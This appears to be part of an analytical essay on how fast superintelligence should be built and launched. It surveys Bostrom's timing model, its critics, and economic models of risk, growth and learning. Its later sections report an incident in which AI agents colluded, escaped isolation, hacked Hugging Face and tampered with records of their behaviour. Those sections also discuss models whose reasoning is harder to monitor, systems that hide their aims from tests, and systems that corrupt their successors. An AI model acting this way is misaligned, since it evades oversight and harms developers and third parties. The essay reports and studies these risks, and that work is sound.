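So far every year of life has counted equally, including the thousandth, but Bostrom also considers cases where years count differently. He first applies a discount rate of 3%, so that people care less about a year of life the further off it is. He then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he assumes that each extra year adds less value as a life gets longer. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Using a strength for this effect based on health economics studies, he values a life 35 times as long at about 14 times as much.

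The table follows a starting risk of 50% through these changes. The waits are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formulas.

| Assumption added at each step | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year | Highest risk worth taking if safety never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 9.4 years | None | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 44% |
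| Life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | None | 72% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

Discounting matters most for the 97% figure. At an ordinary discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years have a present value of only about 33 years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, so the highest risk they should accept for it falls by more than half.

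The wait of seven to eleven years at 10% progress is much more stable. It depends mainly on how fast safety work lowers the risk compared with how fast people die, and only slightly on how large the benefits of success would be. In the last row, though, the best policy is still to launch with a 21% risk of killing everyone.

### Old and young

An average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict between people who are likely to die soon and people who are not. The rule for when to stop waiting can also be applied to one person, using that person's own death rate. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should want to launch once the risk from launching is below about 48%, if that risk is falling by a tenth a year. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. On length of life alone, she gains nothing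 from launching this year and should want to wait until ageing begins to raise her death rate.

Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. He then considers giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, as many theories of justice do. This would bring the best launch date forward, because the worse off have less to lose and less time to wait. On average, he argues, people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

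The conclusion depends on what makes someone badly off. The old deserve priority if it is having few years left, and the young do if it is having lived only a short time. Bostrom rejects the second standard. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they get a treatment, but there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the ten-year-old has a better claim just for having lived less. Bostrom prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries this also favours most older people, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

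Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. On this view, a young person has a great deal to lose from a failed launch and an old person has little to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date would be much later. He suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Many old people don't share the view even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

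His case against the full-life view is persuasive, but giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't clearly favour launching sooner. If a launch fails, the person who fares worst is a child who dies at five. If lifespan determines who is badly off, any assessment of a policy that might kill every child needs to include those short lives as well as the lives of people about to die of old age.

### Reaching the capability, then pausing

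The simplest model assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers had built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deployed it widely. Researchers could then test the system itself instead of only its weaker predecessors, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with safety research. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow.

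In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and the risk falls at 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years, which lowers it to about 26%, and then launch. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

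At the present death rate, a pause of 1.3 years would result in about 80 million deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction from 50% to 26% would save about 1.9 billion lives on average. So even someone who counts only people now alive should want this pause, provided safety work reduces the risk as much as Bostrom assumes.

In another scenario the system is five years away, and the risk falls by only 5% a year until it arrives. If developers can choose their speed, the best plan is to get the system immediately, when the risk is 50%, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach the capability quickly and slow down before deploying it.

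The first half of this advice needs more support than the second. It assumes that early safety work achieves little and later work achieves a lot, and Bostrom chose both rates by judgment. It also relies on the exaggerated death rate, which overstates how many people would die during the five years. And it assumes that developers who have hurried will be able to stop when it is time to pause. If they can't, hurrying brings the danger sooner and the pause never happens. Bostrom also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

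Pausing also gives developers time to test. In Bostrom's final model, developers don't know whether the system's initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability of failing equals the risk at that moment. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk eight times out of ten. One test therefore does little to distinguish them, though repeated failures do reveal a very dangerous system.

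The best plan is then to let test results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to about 3 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers launch sooner when the results are good. The benefit depends on whether developers are willing to wait when the results are bad. It also depends on whether the results are accurate, and Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims.

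### Future people and people's own wishes

Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He objects mainly that they count only people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and his 2003 paper argued that even long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström thinks that by labelling the new analysis "person-affecting", Bostrom can disown its conclusions while others use them to justify an AI race. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late.

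Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar complaints when Bostrom posted it on the forum LessWrong. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view may be one part of a better view, but that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks working out what each part implies is a normal way to do philosophy. He also said that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally.

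That is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but a weaker one of the paper's summary, which calls surgery the right comparison without limiting the claim to people now alive. Even a little concern for later generations changes the results considerably. One reader reprogrammed the model to see what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth a year, the best purely selfish wait is eight months, which gives each person 1,120 expected years. People willing to give up 10% of that, leaving 1,008 years, would wait eleven years. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with about 19% after eight months. The sacrifice is modest because, close to the best date, a longer delay reduces each person's expected years only slightly while the risk keeps falling.

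Another objection is that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother near death might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers.

They may cancel out among the living, but Häggström points out that Bostrom leaves out people's concern for generations not yet born. No opposite wish balances the wish for one's children to have children of their own, since hardly anyone wants humanity to end. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying soon in return for living to a thousand. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble, and he complains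 that Bostrom never mentions consent. One of Bostrom's defenders in the LessWrong discussion questioned how strongly people care about the distant future, pointing to falling birth rates and to surveys in which people don't regard extinction as uniquely bad.

### Doubts about the 1,400 years

Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even at a high level of risk. One reader was mistaken to claim that, with a figure of a billion years, launching immediately would be best in the model in all but extreme cases. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth a year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The change is small because, once the possible gain is very large, people should care mainly about their chance of getting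 it.

A lower life expectancy after superintelligence would change the results much more. If superintelligence left ageing unsolved and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait in the same case would be about 19 years. Unequal access would also lower average life expectancy. If one person in ten received the full benefit and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 176 years. The highest risk worth taking would then fall from 97% to 77%, although the people who gained nothing would have no reason to accept any risk.

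Another reader noticed a footnote under which the risk can mean the expected share of people who die. The first calculation would then also justify a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% slightly more than 1,400 years each. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that average life expectancy rises, and that the simple model leaves out how benefits are shared. However, the paper's table with the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

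Saving these lives may not require superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if ordinary research or more limited AI could slow ageing, people could wait much longer for a safe launch. In his example, people learn that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of dying first than they now run in ten. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and one reader thought this a serious omission because the paper treats other uncertainties so thoroughly. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to place any pause late.

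This possibility weakens the argument for haste more than doubts about the 1,400 years do. In the decade case, automated researchers might do much of the medical work before anyone built the most dangerous systems. The deaths would then be a much stronger reason to speed up medicine than to speed up superintelligence.

### What the argument implies about speed after launch

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, not how quickly the world should change afterwards. In his model the benefits arrive at once, which is roughly the hours case for medicine. To show how much the speed after launch matters, the table assumes instead that the death rate stays at 1/40 a year after a successful launch until the full medical benefits arrive, and then drops to 1/1,400. The last column again uses a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth a year.

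| Time until full medical benefits | Expected years of life after a successful launch | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,400 | 9.4 years |
| Ten years | about 1,100 | 9.4 years |
| A century | about 150 | 12 years |

The best launch date hardly changes even though the value of a successful launch changes a great deal, so we can learn very little about the best speed afterwards from knowing when to launch. Most of the loss in value comes between ten years and a century. The table understates that loss because its constant death rate lets 8% of people survive the century, when almost nobody now alive would.

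The table also exaggerates the advantage of hours over a decade, because the model overestimates near-term deaths. At the actual death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or just under 8% of those now alive. Someone who counted only the survival of people now alive should therefore refuse to shorten the wait from a decade to hours if that added more than about eight percentage points to the risk of extinction. If the benefits arrived steadily over the decade, the limit would be about four points.

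The deaths of people now alive are a strong reason to shorten the wait from a century to a decade, but a weak reason to shorten it further to a day, because each further increase in speed saves fewer people. Cutting the wait from ten years to five would save about 310 million lives. Cutting it from one year to one day would save about 62 million, which would justify less than one percentage point of extra risk. A transition that took hours would also leave no time for the tests and the pause before deployment that remove nearly half the danger in Bostrom's scenario.

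## What speed does to humanity's chance of survival

Bostrom's argument for haste counts only people now alive. More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion. He estimated that if ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays spreading into space.

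Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favour hurrying as much as possible. A delay loses only a short part of the very long future that humanity would lose entirely by going extinct. Because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being.

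On the impersonal view, which counts future people as well as those now alive, squeezing a century of change into a day would justify only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of extra risk to humanity's survival. Speed is therefore good or bad on this view almost entirely because of how it changes the odds of survival. Delay matters much more if only people now alive count, because just under 1% of them would die during a year's delay. That is proportionally about eight million times the loss from the same delay on the impersonal view.

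This result depends on giving distant lives the same weight as near ones. With a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by a year reduces its value by about 1%, close to the figure for people now alive. The result also depends on humanity eventually becoming safe. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would last only another thousand years on average, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten years instead of ten million.

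### Danger that accumulates and danger that comes once

Some dangers accumulate over time. Every year in which countries hold nuclear weapons, or in which someone could engineer a plague, brings another chance of disaster, so slower progress through that period increases the total danger. Other dangers come from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and waiting reduces them only if people use the time to prepare.

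Bostrom mentions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a simple model by Binder, from 2021, that balances the two. Suppose other dangers carry a risk of extinction h each year, a successful superintelligence would end them, and launching it after t years carries a one-off risk p(t). The chance of surviving both kinds of danger is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting helps as long as it raises the chance of a successful launch, in proportional terms, by more than h a year. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal. If the one-off risk falls at a steady rate L, people should launch when it reaches

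p* = h / (h + L)

This is almost the same formula as the one for people now alive, with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of a person's yearly risk of death. Because the extinction risk is much smaller, the best time to launch is much later. If the extinction risk (h) is 0.1% a year and safety work lowers the risk from launching by about 10% a year (L = 0.1), the launch risk should fall to about 1% before launch, compared with 19% for people now alive. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 39 years instead of nine and a half. If safety work lowers the risk by only 1% a year, people now alive do best by launching at once, but humanity as a whole does best by waiting about 170 years.

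The best wait is shorter in a more dangerous world. If h is 1% a year and L is 0.1, the best wait is 17 years and the acceptable risk is 9%. The formula also assumes that safety work continues at the same rate for decades and that nobody else launches first.

Binder's condition is about when to begin the transition, which it treats as a single moment. If the transition takes time, other dangers continue during it. At 0.1% a year, they add up to a 9.5% risk over a century, 1% over a decade and 0.0003% over a day. Shortening the transition from a century to a decade would therefore cut the risk by about 8.5 percentage points, while shortening it further to a day would cut it by only one more. At 2% a year, the risk over a decade would be 18%, and the case for a fast transition would be much stronger.

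### Growing out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner develop a broader theory of how danger accumulates. They begin with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity has to pass through each level to reach the next. If it moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and faces half the total danger there.

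This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress then raises the risk in the short run, but humanity still faces less danger in total if it eventually reaches safety. If the danger never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, whatever the speed. Stopping doesn't help either, because a civilisation that froze its technology at a risk of 0.1% a year would have a 63% chance of destroying itself within a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would mostly lead people to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

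They argue that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up a larger share of what they could consume to be safe. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows a similar path as countries develop.

Whether the curve bends down far enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Safety spending must also be effective enough that a society would become less vulnerable over time if it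 held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety.

They illustrate this with a simulation in which γ is 1.5, the economy grows by 2% a year and the risk of catastrophe is now 0.1% a year. In it, the yearly risk rises for about 25 years before it falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A ten-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's reckoning, that increase is worth seven million years of delay.

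The gain comes from skipping ten years of danger, assuming the jump itself is harmless. A risk of slightly over 1% from the jump would cancel the whole benefit.

In the original version of the paper, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. The philosopher David Thorstad thought this model was the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objected that it treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version addresses this objection by making the danger depend directly on technology.

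Objections to the assumption that governments will respond sensibly are harder to answer. One commenter in a forum discussion of the original draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the result applies to an economy that humans still control, and that a failure to coordinate could prevent that result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy, if it lasted, could reverse their conclusion.

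They also assume that everything that affects safety speeds up together. In one of their examples, technology makes the world more dangerous while separate protections improve only with time. If technology advances slowly enough, humanity may survive indefinitely, but above some pace a catastrophe becomes certain. This is a serious problem for the hours case, because treaties, inspections and stocks of vaccine take months or years to put in place. A world that gained a century of technology in a day would face the new dangers with only the protections it already had.

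### When speed itself is dangerous

Much of the danger may come from developing new technologies rather than from living with existing ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time it takes to make the same progress. If ζ is 1, it also doubles the yearly risk, so the total risk stays the same. Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

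The table shows what this rule implies for the three speeds, assuming that a century of technological change at the ordinary pace carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and that policy doesn't respond. The 1% is only an illustration.

| How yearly risk depends on speed | Century of change in 100 years | In ten years | In one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |
| In proportion (ζ = 1) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
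| Somewhat more than in proportion (ζ = 1.5) | 1% | 3% | 85% |
| With its square (ζ = 2) | 1% | 10% | practically certain |

A value of ζ that makes a decade-long transition only moderately worse would make a day-long one disastrous. Nobody has measured ζ, and it may vary with speed. It might be below 1 while people can still react to accidents and far above 1 once they can't, so we could learn little from a modest acceleration about a transition within hours.

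When both kinds of danger are present, the safest speed may lie in between. Suppose the century carries a 10% risk that depends only on how long it lasts and a 1% risk that follows the last row of the table. The total risk is lowest, at about 6%, when the century's progress takes about 32 years, or roughly three times the ordinary pace. Each source then contributes about 3%. At ten times the ordinary pace, the total is back at about 10%, because the danger from speed has grown as much as the other has shrunk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

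A good policy response would make faster progress safer. A government that sees progress speeding up has more reason to take precautions, and one precaution can protect against several experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases works just as well whether one laboratory or ten might cause an outbreak. If γ is 2 and halving consumption to pay for safety would cut the danger to a quarter, the value of ζ above which faster progress raises the total risk goes from 1 to 3. The higher threshold applies only once people have begun making sacrifices for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that many precautions can't be shared, such as the protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

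Their model assumes that the government adjusts its policy at once. That is a tolerable simplification when technology changes over decades, but a transition within hours would be over before any government could respond. The cause of the acceleration matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build advanced AI. In that model, giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster.

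### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption growth from the usual 2% a year to 10%, but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains. The planner in his model cares about future generations but discounts their welfare, so the benefits of growth count for much more than they do in Bostrom's calculation.

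Running the AI for another year increases consumption but risks human extinction. Jones measures the potential loss by the value of a year of life. In the United States, this is about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000. That ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

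With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that this takes 40 years. People would then be 55 times as rich, but humanity would have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years. At a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, but the example shows how much the answer can change when the yearly risk doubles.

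The weak point of Jones's argument is the assumption that the yearly risk stays the same however fast the economy grows. If AI doubled the growth rate to 20% without adding to the yearly risk, people could reach any given level of wealth with half the total risk. If the yearly risk doubled as well, the total risk would be the same as before. If it quadrupled to 4%, society should refuse to use the AI at all. The argument therefore supports faster growth only if the yearly risk rises proportionally less than the growth rate.

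Jones's other model replaces the yearly risk with a one-off risk that comes when society adopts AI. It also includes the most extreme outcome, immediate infinite consumption. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption at once and longer lives |
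|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The most generous assumption about a transition that takes hours is that consumption becomes infinite at once. With γ at 2, this is worth only about 2% more than growth of 10% a year, because well-being has a ceiling and fast growth soon brings people close to it. The instant transition would therefore not be worth choosing if it added more than about two percentage points to the risk of extinction. With γ at 3, the limit is below one point. With γ close to 1, there is hardly any ceiling, and the instant transition would be worth an enormous risk of extinction.

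Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than wealth does, because extra consumption adds less and less to well-being, while extra years of life keep their value. People who care more about the future accept less risk if lifespans stay the same, but more if lives become longer. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate in Jones's model cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If lives also become longer, lowering the rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

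That last figure doesn't justify haste. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, which leaves the death rate at 1% forever. If humanity is going to get the same medicine later, only the generations who live in the meantime lose by waiting. Jones also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster. In his simpler example, where a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. If space and resources limit how many people can live at once, as in Bostrom's estimate for the stars, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and much of the gain would disappear.

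Jones left out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows AI safety to improve during a pause. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, a pause turned out to be the best choice in some cases.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Society can accept slower growth in exchange for safety, but his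 figures also support spending money on it directly.

### Learning before the harm is permanent

Jones's planner knows how large the risk is, but in practice people may have to find out, which is another reason to go slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove harmful. If it does, some industries using it won't be able to switch back, and the damage will grow as the technology becomes more powerful.

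Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. Private companies would adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should often adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. Suppose an industry produces 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one, but the new one would cause damage of 180 a year after a disaster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, the harm has a 10% chance of appearing each year, and the industry has a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. Future income is discounted at 5% a year. If the old technology improves by 1% a year and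 the new one by 3%, switching now brings a gain of 20 this year and an expected loss of 55. If the new technology improves by 4% instead, this year's gain is still 20, but the expected loss rises to 85 because the damage grows as the technology improves. Waiting also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Their result is about how quickly people should use a technology and doesn't imply that they should invent it slowly. It also concerns damage such as disinformation or mass unemployment more than extinction. But the reason for caution would be stronger for extinction, which is irreversible and would happen everywhere at once.

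With the same figures, the slower of the three speeds leave much more time to learn whether the technology is harmful. After a day without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful is still practically 20%. After ten years without one, the chance falls to about 8%, and after a century to almost nothing. Anyone who let the technology spread through the whole economy in a day would be accepting practically all of the original 20% risk.

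The case for waiting depends on the assumption that people learn as much about the harm when few industries use the technology as when many do. Gans (2024) changes that assumption and finds that if people discover harms only by using the technology, they learn nothing during a delay, and faster adoption may be better as long as they can still withdraw the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, concludes that the case for a pause depends on whether people can learn about the harms during it. Trial and error is a reasonable way to find out whether AI harms schoolchildren's learning, but it can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from it. For that danger, people have to rely on tests, smaller accidents and safety research.

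In the model in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, developing AI more slowly without safety research increases the danger. The same advances are spread over more months, so the one-off danger of each advance stays the same while the accumulating danger lasts longer. Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that AI could go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. In the group's example, development at that speed, with the usual small share of computing power going to safety, has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control.

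Gan then considers a company that stops improving its AI, puts all its computing power into safety research, and later repeats the original 18 months of development at the original speed. Because the company's computing power quadruples in a year, after a year's delay the same research takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. In Gan's calculation, preparing in this way lowers the risk to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the fitted figures suggest.

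How well this works depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the most capable system would be 57 times as dangerous as a limit of about 1% a month allows. If the company used all its computing power for safety, the danger would halve every 2.9 months and reach the limit after about 17 months. The company has up to 30 months for development before a rival catches up. If safety research were only slightly more than half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

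Researchers could in principle use the same approach before a transition that took hours, but they would have to do all the useful work before it began. They would be studying weaker systems to protect people from machines that didn't yet exist. Gan finds that the required productivity becomes harder to estimate when early research achieves less or its lessons stop applying to later systems.

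## What speed does to human control of the machines

The catastrophe in Gan's example is that people permanently lose control of AI. People control an AI system as long as they can tell what it is doing, correct its faults and stop it. A misaligned system becomes much more dangerous once they can't. (A small group might also use obedient machines to seize power, which is a separate danger.) Wiener feared that people would lose control simply because they react more slowly than machines, which could happen with any fast machine, however long it took to invent. The question here is whether rapid progress makes people more likely to lose control than slower progress towards the same systems would.

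Ord expects AI research done by AI to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. Capabilities would advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and public understanding.

### How faster progress could weaken control

Developers learn how to make a new system safe partly from the faults of the one before it. This works best when the two systems are similar. If progress ran at ten times today's pace and training a leading model still took three months, each new system would be ahead of the last by what now takes developers two and a half years. The jumps in capability can also grow even if new systems arrive at regular intervals, for example when capability squares with each generation. Ord warns that larger jumps would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

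Developers could keep the jumps small by building new systems more often, but they would then have less time to examine each one. If generations start at 90 days and shrink by 30% each time, as in the earlier illustration, a 30-day safety check fits within each of the first four but not the fifth. From then on, developers must either wait for the check to finish or let a system they haven't fully checked help build the next one. Chan and colleagues point out that people would also have less time to agree to slow or abandon a dangerous line of development.

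They also expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults as machines take over the research. Expertise disappears over years, as experienced researchers leave and fewer newcomers learn the work. It may start to decline before the machines are ready. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task once people expect AI to take it over. A transition within hours would leave human expertise intact but give nobody time to use it, whereas one over several decades would offer many chances to step in but might end with few people able to judge the machines' work without help from other machines.

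Finally, a system that helps build its successor could pass on its faults. Ord considers the possibility that a single misaligned system deliberately corrupts every later one, and Chan and colleagues write about misaligned systems "poisoning" their successors. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices and all later generations inherit. The chance that the latest system has such a fault is then 18% after ten generations and 64% after fifty.

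Those percentages depend on the number of generations, not on how long each one takes. Going more slowly helps only if people use the time to lower the 2% or to find faults that have already spread. A fault that takes a year to discover will have passed through about four generations if each lasts three months, or 52 if each lasts a week.

### What happened in 2026

Some of these problems have already appeared at today's pace. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead worked together, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with records of their behaviour. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably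 responsible, according to its technical report. The company later paused some of its training.

OpenAI has also said that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has become harder to monitor. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra.

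A leading developer can therefore lose track of what its systems are doing without any intelligence explosion, and more capable systems aren't necessarily easier to supervise. But we can't tell from these events whether slower progress would have prevented them, since a company might make the same mistakes at half the speed. We also can't tell how agents that are far more capable would behave. OpenAI contained these agents, investigated, and strengthened its safeguards. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers, where they would be hard to contain. The July incident let people learn from a weaker system, and they would miss such lessons if capabilities advanced in larger jumps.

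### Whether AI can speed up safety research too

The case against speed is much weaker if AI accelerates safety research as much as everything else. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up now that AI models help develop their successors. One possible answer is to have AI do the alignment research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model help with something harmful).

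For each fault, five automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the result with the others. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it closed, averaged over three to five public benchmarks. They calculated the average so that a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one benchmark. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The automated researchers never saw the benchmark questions and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

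The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had not targeted, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, models trained with these methods did better than the originals in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the automated researchers overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result mainly as evidence for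 a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods and people refine them.

However, giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. That is encouraging for the speed of safety research, but it also gives companies less reason to keep people involved, at least on problems with clear scores.

In the test most relevant to an intelligence explosion, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

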